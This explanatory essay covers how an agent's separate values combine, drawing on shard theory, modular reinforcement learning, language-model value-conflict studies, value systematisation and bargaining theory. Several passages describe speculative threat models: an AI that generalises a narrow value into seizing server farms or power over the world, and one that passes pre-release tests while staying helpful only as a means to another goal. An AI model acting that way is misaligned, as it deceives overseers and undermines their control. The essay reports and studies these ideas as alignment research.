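Computer scientists have built agents with separate values on purpose. In modular reinforcement learning, each module has its own reward and learns its own scores for the available actions. The agent commonly adds up the modules' scores for each action and takes the action with the highest total, which is the addition rule without the randomness.

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars described a flaw in this design in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). If each module learns its scores as though it will control every later choice, the scores are too high. For example, a robot might be halfway between its charger and a dirty patch of floor. The charging module scores each action as if the robot will head for the charger next, and the cleaning module does so as if the robot will head for the dirt. By both sets of scores, waiting one more moment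 loses very little reward. Even a tiny reward for standing still can then keep the robot there indefinitely.

If each module learns from what the whole agent does, and the agent's reward is the sum of the modules' rewards, the modules' scores add up to the correct total. Shards should mostly learn this way, because reinforcement follows what the whole agent did, not what one shard would have done alone.

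In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), Zack Dulberg, Rachit Dubey and colleagues asked whether modules have advantages of their own. Their simulated agents moved around a grid and had to keep several bodily variables near a target level. The variables fell over time, and the resources that restored them were in different places. The modular agent had a separate network for each need and added up their scores. The comparison agent had a single network that learned from one combined measure of how well it was meeting its needs.

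The modular agents did better, particularly when the environment changed or the number of needs grew. They also explored more, without the experimenters adding random actions. As one need became urgent, its module steered the agent towards a different part of the grid, where the agent learned things that were useful later.

An agent with several values can outperform one with a single combined value, at least in simulations like these. But the designers built the modules and gave each one its own reward, so they didn't show that a single network would divide itself this way. Shard theory has to explain how separate values could form without anyone separating the rewards. If they do form, their performance advantage is some reason to doubt that training would always remove them.

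### Value conflicts in language models

Researchers can give language models thousands of choices between conflicting values and record which values they favor. This shows whether the result is stable, but not how a model combines its values internally.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs of values from Huang and colleagues' list of the values in Claude's conversations. They had language models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, somebody addressing the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by half. They then graded twelve models' replies from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. Of about 300,000 varied requests, at least two models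 disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

Some of the differences were between companies. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. Business effectiveness showed no clear pattern by company, although some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others. The researchers suspect that developers think less about such values when training a model's character.

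Developers' written guidelines could be one source of the weights. Three language models judged the replies of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's detailed published guidelines. In a random sample of the conflicts, the judges faulted all five replies 1.1 per cent of the time. Where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1 per cent. If five models give different answers and all of them break the guidelines, there may be no answer that follows them. For example, the guidelines told models to assume good intentions and also to avoid enabling harm, and some requests have both a research use and a dangerous one. When guidelines list principles without weights, the weights have to be set in training. However, pairs of judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, so some of these faults may reflect how the judges read the guidelines.

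Such tests are needed partly because models can't accurately report their own priorities. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares what models claim to value with what they choose in 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each dilemma offers two actions, and each action supports one or more of 16 values. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and these wins determine each value's Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players.

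These ratings are closely related to the addition rule. In the standard Elo formula, one side's chance of winning depends only on the difference between two fixed numbers, which is the same as softmax with two options. A single rating for each value therefore averages over the contexts that matter according to shard theory.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 direct questions about which of two values was more important. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth of 16 values when asked, but first in the dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 1 means perfect agreement and −1 an exact reversal. With so few values, neither figure is reliably different from zero. The stated rankings were therefore of little use for predicting choices, but there is no good evidence that the models' choices tended to reverse them.

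The rankings from the dilemmas predicted some other behaviour. Across 28 models, those that rated privacy higher tended to do better on HarmBench, a test of whether people can get a model to behave harmfully (correlation 0.51), while those that rated care higher tended to do worse (−0.48). These correlations are moderate, and several of the models came from the same families, so the 28 results aren't independent. The dilemmas also describe imagined situations, and a model might choose differently if it had real files and a real deadline.

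Chiu and colleagues found that the rankings barely changed when models did more reasoning before they answered, but changed considerably depending on who was affected. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AI systems, while communication ranked 6.3 places lower.

The form of the question also affects which values a model favours. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025), Andy Liu and colleagues found that models tended to favour protective values, such as harmlessness, in multiple-choice questions. The models shifted towards personal values, such as the user's autonomy, when they wrote free replies to a simulated user.

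More recent models show the same sensitivity. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 40-item psychological questionnaire about values and 1,440 questions about concrete conflicts. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values. Benevolence and tradition had higher priority in the conflicts than in the questionnaire in all ten models, while power and conformity had lower priority in nine. GPT-4o wrote the conflict questions and graded the answers, but its grades agreed with human annotators' grades about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

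The researchers also shifted the models' answers by giving them roles. A model told to argue as a security official leaned towards security, and one told to argue as a civil-rights activist leaned towards privacy. Across ten models and ten values, the scores fell in the expected order in 93 of 100 cases, with the neutral prompt in the middle. But the models may only have been following instructions, without any change in their values.

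Pressure is a better test because it doesn't indicate which value the model should favour. When researchers warned that delay would cause systemic failure and demanded an immediate, binding choice, security gained priority and hedonism lost it in all ten models. Self-direction lost priority in most of them, even though every model had declined to condemn it when the researchers invited criticism. In shard terms, urgency may raise the weight of security as a missed meal raises the weight of hunger. But the researchers also forbade compromise, which could change the choice without changing any weight, just as taking away the sandwich in the hunger example makes going without food the most likely choice. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to keep the urgency but allow compromise.

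## How narrow values get absorbed into broader ones

Settling one choice doesn't have to change the values behind it. The woman who buys a sandwich on the way to her friend's house still likes food and her friend as much as before. Over years, though, some of a person's values can absorb others. Critics of shard theory complain that it describes the beginning and end of this process but not the middle.

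### The gap between reflexes and agents

Shards start as reflexes, such as the baby's habit of grabbing juice. Turner expects the shards of a mature agent to eventually reach a "values handshake", a lasting compromise from which the agent then acts. Reflexes can't form such a compromise because they can't represent what other shards will do later.

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, finds shard theory frustrating. He thinks it mostly restates what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, and he doesn't consider it a theory or even a hypothesis. Pope and Turner wrote that shards are "just" collections of smaller shards, and that most of them optimise about as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does. Ngo objects to the "just" because he wants to know how heuristics combine into larger units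 that pursue goals. He thinks the theory's advocates have neglected this question because they were so determined to reject the picture of a single-minded maximiser.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, likes the theory better but makes a similar criticism. He asks how rules like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" turn into shards that have their own beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. He adds that explaining a rational agent as a group of smaller rational agents leaves the rationality of the smaller agents unexplained.

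Turner agreed that there was "a substantial gap" and said he was working on an outline of how shards might plan. He later said he had got stuck and burned out before publishing more than the basics, and had turned to experiments instead.

He had already sketched part of an answer in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), where he imagines training an AI system to care about diamonds. At some point the system learns general machinery for proposing a rough plan, predicting its consequences and revising it. A diamond shard that connects to this machinery can push any plan towards more diamonds, so the system might decide to take over server farms even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. In the same way, a woman who came to love mountains on school trips can use what she knows about mortgages and train timetables to move near them.

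This explains how a shard can reach far beyond the situations that formed it. It doesn't explain how several shards become one, since the diamond shard still steers the agent only toward diamonds. A commenter on the same post doubted that training would favour a shard just because it was already successful, since each training step seems to strengthen everything that helped to produce the right result, including the weaker shards. But the commenter suggested that successful parts of a network might instead take over unsuccessful ones early in training and leave them no room to grow. Turner thought the field would probably need a better theory of how values form.

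### Old values as special cases

In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo proposes that the middle stage is value systematisation, a process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. He takes the idea from science, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity. He also compares it to grokking, in which a neural network stops improving on its training examples but, after much more training, suddenly gets much better at new ones. The usual explanation is that the network has found a simpler rule.

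His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. Utilitarians start with much the same moral feelings as everyone else. Suppose a student cares about being kind to her family, fair to her classmates, and honest. She learned these values separately, and they sometimes conflict. Then she comes across the concept of welfare, notices that kindness, fairness and honesty all tend to increase it, and begins to think of them as three ways of increasing welfare.

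Someone who comes to value welfare in general soon applies that value to cases her old values never covered, such as hens in factory farms or people a century from now, even if she had no feelings about them before. She also revises the values she started with. She once valued honesty for its own sake, but now she values it only because it usually makes people better off, so she may as well lie whenever a lie would do more good.

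After systematisation, honesty may have no influence of its own left, even though the student still tells the truth most of the time. By contrast, when hunger outweighs friendship for an evening, friendship can still win the next day. In shard terms, Ngo describes systematisation as a coalition that leaves some shards with almost no power. He is therefore sceptical of the argument that AI is unlikely to be dangerous because it will have many shards, since some good shards may not last.

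### Simplicity against conservatism

According to *Value systematization*, an agent has to balance simplicity against preserving its existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism. Utilitarians care so much about simplicity that they accept conclusions most people find appalling. Other people systematise their values less. Someone who is upset about a polluted river and a felled forest may come to think of herself as an environmentalist, and a boy who loves winning games may grow up wanting to achieve something great. In other areas, people hardly systematise at all. For example, someone who likes olives, anchovies and crisps doesn't usually conclude that she really values salt.

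Ngo gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the trade-off might work. Suppose an agent with values $V$ adopts the new values $V'$ that minimise

$$K(V') + \lambda\, D(V, V'),$$

where $K$ measures how complicated the new values are, $D$ measures how far they depart from the old ones, and $\lambda$ is the agent's conservatism. Say that keeping three separate rules has a complexity of 6 and a departure of 0, while a single principle has a complexity of 2 and a departure of 5. The agent keeps its rules if $\lambda$ is above 0.8 and adopts the principle if $\lambda$ is a little lower. But having no values at all is simpler still. If that has a complexity of 0 and a departure of 10, an agent with $\lambda$ below 0.4 will give up caring about anything. So a preference for simplicity can't explain systematisation alone. It has to be strong enough to change the old values but not strong enough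 to erase them.

In a neural network, both pressures could come from training. Networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency by penalising large weights. But each training step changes a network only slightly, and developers have reasons to prefer models whose behaviour doesn't suddenly shift. Ngo admits that nobody has a good way to measure either pressure inside a network.

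Simplicity also depends on the concepts an agent already has. An atheist is unlikely to simplify her values to "do what God wants". Ngo uses this point to argue against a well-known worry that an AI system might simplify its values to something absurd, such as filling the universe with tiny molecular squiggles. Even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, so "power" or "human flourishing" might be about as simple for it as a particular arrangement of atoms. The squiggles would also be alien to its earlier values. Ngo expects early AI systems of human-level generality to be more conservative than people about simplifying their values, because they have more room for complicated values than human brains do.

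Values can also get narrower, which Ngo calls value concretisation. Suppose a system has learned to want resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns as much reward as wanting resources. If wanting money is also simpler, the broader value may disappear. Something similar may happen to people who start out wanting to do good in general and end up caring mainly about one cause.

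### How ordinary values could produce a dangerous one

Ngo thinks systematisation is the most plausible way for an advanced AI system to acquire the kind of broad goal that would make taking over worthwhile. He expects such a system to start with a mixture of values. Its users would approve of some, such as honesty and obedience, and would approve of others, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools, only in certain contexts. They might also mistakenly reward bad values, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving it.

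At first the system would behave acceptably, because anything extreme would conflict with many of its values at once. But one simple value, gaining power over the world, covers curiosity, access to tools and a habit of stockpiling resources. If the system comes to see these as ways of gaining power, it will want power in every situation, including those where it used to want only a better search engine.

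The same process can have a good result. Obedience and human morality might combine into a value of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. The outcome depends on which values combine, and nobody knows how to predict that.

Timing makes matters worse, since an unfamiliar situation may trigger the process. A politician may promise to govern well and mean it, but think seriously about what she wants to do with power only after she has won the election. Similarly, tests of an AI system before its release could find mostly good values because it really had mostly good values at the time. Its behaviour might not change straight away either, because it could go on being helpful as a means to something else.

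A commenter found it more plausible that AI systems would seek power as a means to other goals, as political movements do, than for its own sake. Ngo answered that a system's final goals will probably be related to what its training rewarded, which will probably include gathering tools and resources. People can come to want money for its own sake, as misers do, so the idea isn't far-fetched. Concretisation could work against it, though. If a hidden goal hardly ever affects what a system does, training might replace it with the simpler arrangement of just caring about people. Ngo agrees that all of this is very speculative.

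### Whether an agent would bother

Wei Dai asked in the comments why conflicts between values need fixing. An agent could follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as people often do. The addition rule shows this is possible, since it produces a choice from any set of scores without a broader principle.

Ngo's answer, given to another commenter, is that separate values are often unclear as well as in conflict. Someone who values honesty may not know whether leaving out an important fact is a lie. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, but wouldn't push a man in front of it, and they can't say why the lever should matter. Ngo thinks a capable mind will notice when part of its thinking doesn't make sense and correct it. But it could do so without any new principle, by just adding an exception for each hard case, as a further commenter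 pointed out. Chess players get better partly by learning when the rules of thumb they started with don't apply.

Dai offered other explanations for why people simplify their morals. They may need values they can put into words in order to reason about them, or may want to show others that they hold the approved values. Moral philosophers may win status for neat theories. Simplicity works well in science, and people may also carry a taste for it over to values, even though it may not work well there.

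Interviews by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt suggest that the habit is at least partly cultural. He told twelve groups stories about acts that were disgusting but harmed nobody, including one about a man who did something obscene with a dead chicken before eating it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority, 73 per cent, tolerated what the man did. It bothered them as much as it bothered anyone else, but they overruled their disgust because nobody was hurt. When Haidt asked working-class adults a few blocks away why it was wrong, many stared at him in disbelief. So some people learn to absorb disgust into a concern about harm, and others don't. Language models are trained on a great deal of text by people who have learned this, and might pick it up from them.

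Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks that most apparent systematisation is only translation. Suppose a voter cares about just two people, her friends Alice and Bob, and wants each of them to have a job. She can't work out how every economic policy would affect them, so she looks at the whole economy and asks what each state of it would mean for her friends. If $e$ is a state of the economy and $x$ is what happens to Alice and Bob, the value she should place on $e$ is

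$$u'(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(x) \mid e\right],$$

the average value of what happens to them in that state. Say a job for either friend is worth 1. In a boom Alice has a 95 per cent chance of a job and Bob 90 per cent, which makes a boom worth 1.85. In a recession their chances are 85 and 60 per cent, which makes it worth 1.45. She will campaign for growth like someone who values it for its own sake.

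A voter who has only translated her values will oppose a plan for growth that would close the factory where both her friends work. If her love for her friends has instead become a special case of wanting prosperity, she may support the plan. Ruthenis thinks an ideal agent would never lose track of which value is the real one, and that people lose track only because their values drift.

Ngo agreed that this would be true of an agent with a perfect world model. But real agents have to revise their concepts, and he argued that a value can change when the concept behind it does. His example is an agent that wants one particular gear to keep turning. The gear constantly repairs itself, so it eventually contains none of its original atoms. The agent may then find it simpler to care about "the gear that moves the piston", whichever gear that is. Ruthenis replied that the agent has learned what it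 valued all along. It is hard to think of an observation that would decide between the two views in this case, but they lead to different predictions about the voter.

Jan Kulveit doubted that people who claim to live by one principle actually do so. Many self-described hardcore utilitarians seemed to him to have a somewhat confused verbal part that conflicts with the rest of them and sometimes suppresses it. Another commenter compared a stated principle to a map. Someone may follow the map when it conflicts with her real values, but she still has those values and will probably feel bad about going against them. If this is right, the student still values honesty, and might act on it again after seeing a friend hurt. Ngo replied to Kulveit that some people systematise far more than others of similar intelligence, and that this difference needs explaining even if nobody systematises completely.

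### Whether larger models rank outcomes more consistently

If capable minds tend to systematise their values, we might expect larger language models to make more coherent choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that they do. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

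They then gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible. To predict how often a model will prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2, they divided the gap between the averages by the combined spread,

$$z = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}.$$

The predicted chance is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If a parrot has an average utility of 2 and a bicycle 1, each with a variance of 1, the model is predicted to choose the parrot about 76 per cent of the time. The better these predictions fit the model's actual choices, the closer the model comes to having one consistent ranking.

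The fit improved as models got larger. Larger models also had more definite preferences and fewer cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) adopts their method and treats the finding as a serious challenge to the view that models only reflect biases in their training data.

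There is reason for more caution, because the models could not answer that they had no preference or that the question made no sense. They also only stated their preferences, and Chiu and colleagues found that what models say they value can be a poor guide to what they choose in a dilemma. A larger model may simply understand the descriptions better, and so answer more consistently about what a sensible person would prefer.

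A consistent ranking doesn't require broad values, so fewer cycles alone can't show systematisation. A child could rank 500 toys without any cycles and have a separate reason for liking each one. The fitted utilities are likewise 500 separate averages. Systematisation would mean that a few simple features, such as the number of people helped, came to predict nearly all the utilities, and that the remaining exceptions disappeared as training went on.

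### Whether their failures are consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at coherence from the opposite direction. They asked whether models fail in the same way each time, as a system with a wrong goal would, or in a different way each time. They split a model's error into two parts,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

and defined incoherence as variance divided by error. An archer whose arrows all land in the same spot to the left of the target has an incoherence of 0. One whose arrows scatter evenly around the bullseye has an incoherence of 1.

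The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. On every task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Hard questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern, because long attempts were much more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time to one question about being disconnected.

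The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Because incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. If a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance, the large model has half the variance but an incoherence of 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the small one.

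Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But an agent's mistakes can vary while its goal stays the same. A traveller who wants to get to Paris but can't read the timetable may take a different wrong train every day. Bias, or consistent error, isn't the same as a wrong goal either, since a model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong may just have learned incorrect chemistry.

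The results are also compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, whose models answered with a single letter and so had little time to become erratic. A model might rank outcomes consistently and still pursue them erratically over a long task. In that case, a broad value could form well before it had much effect on what the model achieved, and making the model more reliable would make the value more effective. Developers already have ways to do this, since Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced incoherence, as did giving models a larger reasoning budget.

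Their paper also describes a survey in which one group ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a response to an earlier version of the argument, objects that developers build AI systems very differently from how people and animals came to exist, so the pattern may not carry over. In any case, its author was not reassured by the idea of an incoherent superintelligence and did not believe it could be relied on to sabotage itself.

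## Whether values inside one agent can bargain to a lasting compromise

A bargain between two values would end their conflict while keeping both, unlike absorption, which leaves only one. For example, someone who loves climbing and also loves her ageing mother might climb one weekend and visit her mother the next, and care as much about each as before. In an AI system, a bargain might let good values keep some influence alongside bad ones.

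### The values handshake

Turner expects an agent's shards to make a values handshake, a term borrowed from deals in which separate AI systems agree to pursue a mixture of their goals instead of fighting. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he imagines a system with shards for acquiring, producing, seeing and being near diamonds, and others for power, reward, games and human approval. Suppose it has a brief chance to acquire 100 distant diamonds, while a few others lie close by. Its shard for seeing diamonds is highly active, so it goes to look at the nearby ones and misses the chance. It could have acquired the distant diamonds first and still looked at the others afterwards.

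The better order is a Pareto improvement, a change that gives at least one party more and no party less. The parties here are shards, and a shard gains if the agent gets more of whatever the shard steers it towards. Turner gives a similar example of an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds but daydreams about dogs when it should be working, and so ends up with less of both. He expects that a system able to rewrite itself would remove all such waste by adopting one consistent policy, which would turn its shards into a single stable utility function.

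Both examples involve pure waste, which all the values can agree to stop. Agreement is harder when more of one thing means less of another. Turner also thinks that the agent needn't settle every possible conflict, because working out a policy for bizarre situations takes computing time. Wei Dai asked why it wouldn't adopt an explicit utility function anyway, since that would prevent conflicts even in unforeseen situations. He added that the shards might not be very smart and could choose a bad utility function.

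### Diamonds, staples and twenty comets

Turner suggested that shards with different goals could gain by specialising, since one kind of comet might be better for making diamonds and another for staples. Suppose an agent has ten comets of kind X and ten of kind Y. Each X comet yields 4 diamonds or 1 staple, and each Y comet yields 1 diamond or 4 staples.

| Use of the comets | Diamonds | Staples |
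|---|---|---|
| All for diamonds | 50 | 0 |
| Half of each kind for each use | 25 | 25 |
| X for diamonds, Y for staples | 40 | 40 |
| All for staples | 0 | 50 |

Specialising gives each side 15 more than an even split does. But other divisions, such as 41 diamonds and 36 staples, also beat the even split for both sides, so the sides still need a way to choose one.

John Nash proposed one in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). If $d_D$ and $d_S$ are the numbers of diamonds and staples that the sides would get without a deal, they should choose the available outcome that maximises the product of their gains,

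$$(D - d_D)(S - d_S).$$

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other available outcome may make one side better off without making the other worse off. Sides in identical positions must get identical results. The outcome must stay the same if one side's utility is measured in different units, or if options the sides would not have chosen are removed.

If the even split is the fallback, specialising gives a product of 15 × 15 = 225, and no other division does better. Using one Y comet for diamonds, for instance, gives 16 × 11 = 176.

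Now suppose that a breakdown would leave 35 diamonds and 10 staples, perhaps because the diamond side would seize most of the comets and some would go to waste. Specialising then gives a product of 5 × 30 = 150. If the diamond side also gets $t$ of the Y comets, the product is $(5 + t)(30 - 4t)$, which is highest when $t$ is 1.25. The bargain moves to 41.25 diamonds and 35 staples. The staple side gets less from the same comets because it would do badly without a deal.

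Without a compromise, the agent would presumably keep following whichever shards each context activates. Any compromise would therefore favor a shard that is active most of the time over one that is rarely active, however much the agent's makers preferred the rare one.

Nash's rule avoids one problem with adding up bids, which is that the outcome depends on the scale of each shard's scores. When the hungry woman's shards added their scores, tripling friendship's scores changed what she did. Under Nash's rule, counting staples in boxes of ten divides every product by ten, so the same bargain still has the highest product.

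### Why a compromise can look like a weighted sum

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem (1955) is the main reason to expect a compromise to become a single utility function. It has three premises:

- Each member of a group maximises expected utility, and all of them use the same probabilities.
- The group as a whole also maximises expected utility.
- If every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

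It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant:

$$U = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + \cdots + w_n u_n + c.$$

By the third premise, the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two prospects gives each member the average of their utilities for the two, and by the second premise it must also give the group the average of its own. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, because only functions of this form always preserve averages. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, the weights can all be positive.

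Shards don't fit the first premise well, because the strength of a shard's preferences depends on context. The second premise assumes much of what a values handshake is supposed to bring about. And the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so a shard could have a weight of one in a million without violating the premises.

The same formula also follows without assuming that the group maximises anything. If the sides can toss coins between outcomes, every deal in which neither side can gain without the other losing maximises some weighted sum. Specialising maximises the sum whenever a diamond counts for between a quarter of a staple and four staples. The second Nash bargain, with 41.25 diamonds and 35 staples, maximises it only if a diamond counts for exactly four staples, which gives a score of 4 × 41.25 + 35 = 200. But making 50 diamonds and no staples also scores 200, so an agent that kept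 only the sum would have no reason to honour the staple side's share.

People often care about that share. A father with one ticket to a match and two children who both want it may prefer to toss a coin, even if he would be equally happy for either child to go. An expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its possible outcomes unless the fairness of the toss counts as part of the outcome. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agency, rejects the independence axiom, which rules out this preference, because he thinks rational agents should be able to commit to fair arrangements.

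Differences in belief can also undermine a compromise. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, showed that when two parties with different beliefs make an efficient deal, it gives more weight over time to whichever party predicts events better. Suppose the diamond and staple sides start with equal weights, then an event occurs that the diamond side thought 90 per cent likely and the staple side 10 per cent likely. The weights are now nine to one in the diamond side's favour, and the agent turns every comet into diamonds. Both sides could have agreed to this in advance because each expected to be right. Shards that share one world model would not face this problem, though shards with separate recognition circuits might.

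### A vote among one person's values

Harsanyi's theorem uses the strength of each member's preferences. If only each member's ranking of the options is available, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies instead. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single person in *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker* (1986), treating the person's different points of view as voters.

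A man choosing between three flats cares about price, quiet and space. He ranks the flats A, B, C on price; B, C, A on quiet; and C, A, B on space. Flat A beats B on two of the three counts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If he goes by majority, he will prefer another flat to whichever one he has chosen, so he can keep switching forever.

Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. With at least three options, no rule can turn the rankings of two or more voters into one complete and consistent ranking while meeting four conditions. The rule must work for any combination of rankings. If every voter ranks one option above another, the overall ranking must do the same. The overall order of two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. And no voter may be a dictator, whose preferences always win.

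An agent could avoid this problem by breaking any of these conditions. Its shards grew out of one history, so some combinations of rankings may never come up. If its shards have a common scale, it might also measure how strongly each one favours an option, as the addition rule does. Or it could leave some pairs of options unranked.

### Committees whose members can each veto a change

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) explores the last of these escapes. For example, a committee might change its pizza order only if no member objects. If one member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushrooms, they will swap a plain pizza for either topping. Once they have one of the toppings, they will keep it, because one member would object to switching to the other.

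The committee's preferences are incomplete, but unlike those of the man with the flats, they never form a cycle. Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. Each member has its own ranking, and the committee prefers one option to another only when every member ranks it higher. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example. Wentworth thought that people might be better described as committees of this kind than as single maximisers, because what they want often depends on how they reached their current situation.

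The theorem shows that a committee could produce the same choices, but it doesn't show that people contain any such members.

Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such a committee would not last. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had persuaded Wentworth that its members would do better by making contracts with one another. The new example gives two friends these utilities:

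| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Their joint choices also don't fit a single scale of value. If having no joint preference between two toppings meant valuing them equally, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni. Mushroom would then equal pepperoni, but they both prefer pepperoni.

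John and David could agree to drop their vetoes, but only if both expect to gain. Suppose they expect 20 chances to change mushroom to anchovy and 60 chances to change anchovy to pepperoni, and ignore any chains of trades. If both drop their vetoes completely, John expects to gain 100 points and David expects to lose 20, so David won't agree. If David instead drops his veto with a probability of one third, they expect 20 changes of each kind. The expected number of anchovy pizzas then stays the same, 20 mushroom pizzas are replaced by pepperoni, and each friend expects to gain 20 points.

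Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members will keep making such contracts until the committee acts like a single utility maximiser. They admit several weak points in this argument. For example, the friends judge each trade without considering what might come next, but think far ahead when they write the contract. The friends may also disagree about which trades are likely, in which case there may be no probability that suits both.

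The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the committee loses out only because it vetoes trades one at a time. An agent that looked ahead would see that anchovy leads to pepperoni and accept both trades, without completing its preferences. A short-sighted agent would never know it had missed the pepperoni, so it would have no reason to change. Thornley granted that a far-sighted designer might still complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, and that training might do the same. This exception could matter for shards, since they are short-sighted and training shapes them.

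Contracts can also fail. According to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary arrangement without outside money can guarantee that they make every trade that would benefit both. Another commenter described two people on a desert island who expect a boat that can rescue only one of them. They might agree to toss a coin, but the loser would then have nothing left to lose by fighting. A shard that would disappear under a compromise similarly has little to lose by resisting it.

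### Bargains with a future self

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a bargain that many people seem to make without any formal contract. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argues that the parties are a person's present and future selves. His starting point is that people and animals discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently, so that a reward of size $A$ after a delay $D$ has a present value of

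$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD},$$

where $k$ measures impatience.

Say a woman values another episode of a series at 60 and feeling rested the next day at 100, with $k$ equal to 1 per day. Three days beforehand, the episode is worth 15 to her and feeling rested is worth 20, so she plans an early night. When the evening comes, the episode is worth 60 and feeling rested only 50, so she stays up. She does the same the next night, although every morning she wishes she hadn't.

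Now suppose she believes that she will repeat tonight's choice on the next three nights. Four episodes are worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 to her, and four good nights are worth 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3, so she goes to bed. If she expected her choice to hold for only three nights, including tonight, she would watch the episode, because three episodes are worth 110 and three good nights are worth 108.3.

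A person who bargains with herself to go to bed early every night doesn't need anyone else to enforce the bargain. If she stays up, she loses confidence that she will go to bed early tomorrow, and with it much of her reason to go to bed tonight. But the same mechanism makes her rule fragile, because she can always tell herself that tonight is an exception. Ainslie thinks this is why people favour clear rules, and why such rules can become compulsive. A drinker may find it easier to drink nothing than to drink a little, because it is hard to argue about what counts as nothing.

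Experiments offer some support for the idea that linking choices together increases patience. In 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found that students were more willing to wait for a larger reward when they faced a linked series of similar choices. In 2003, George Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats when one choice determined three rewards in a row. Rats presumably don't negotiate, so linking choices can produce patience without much sophistication. However, the experimenters linked the rewards for the rats, while a person outside the lab has to do that for herself.

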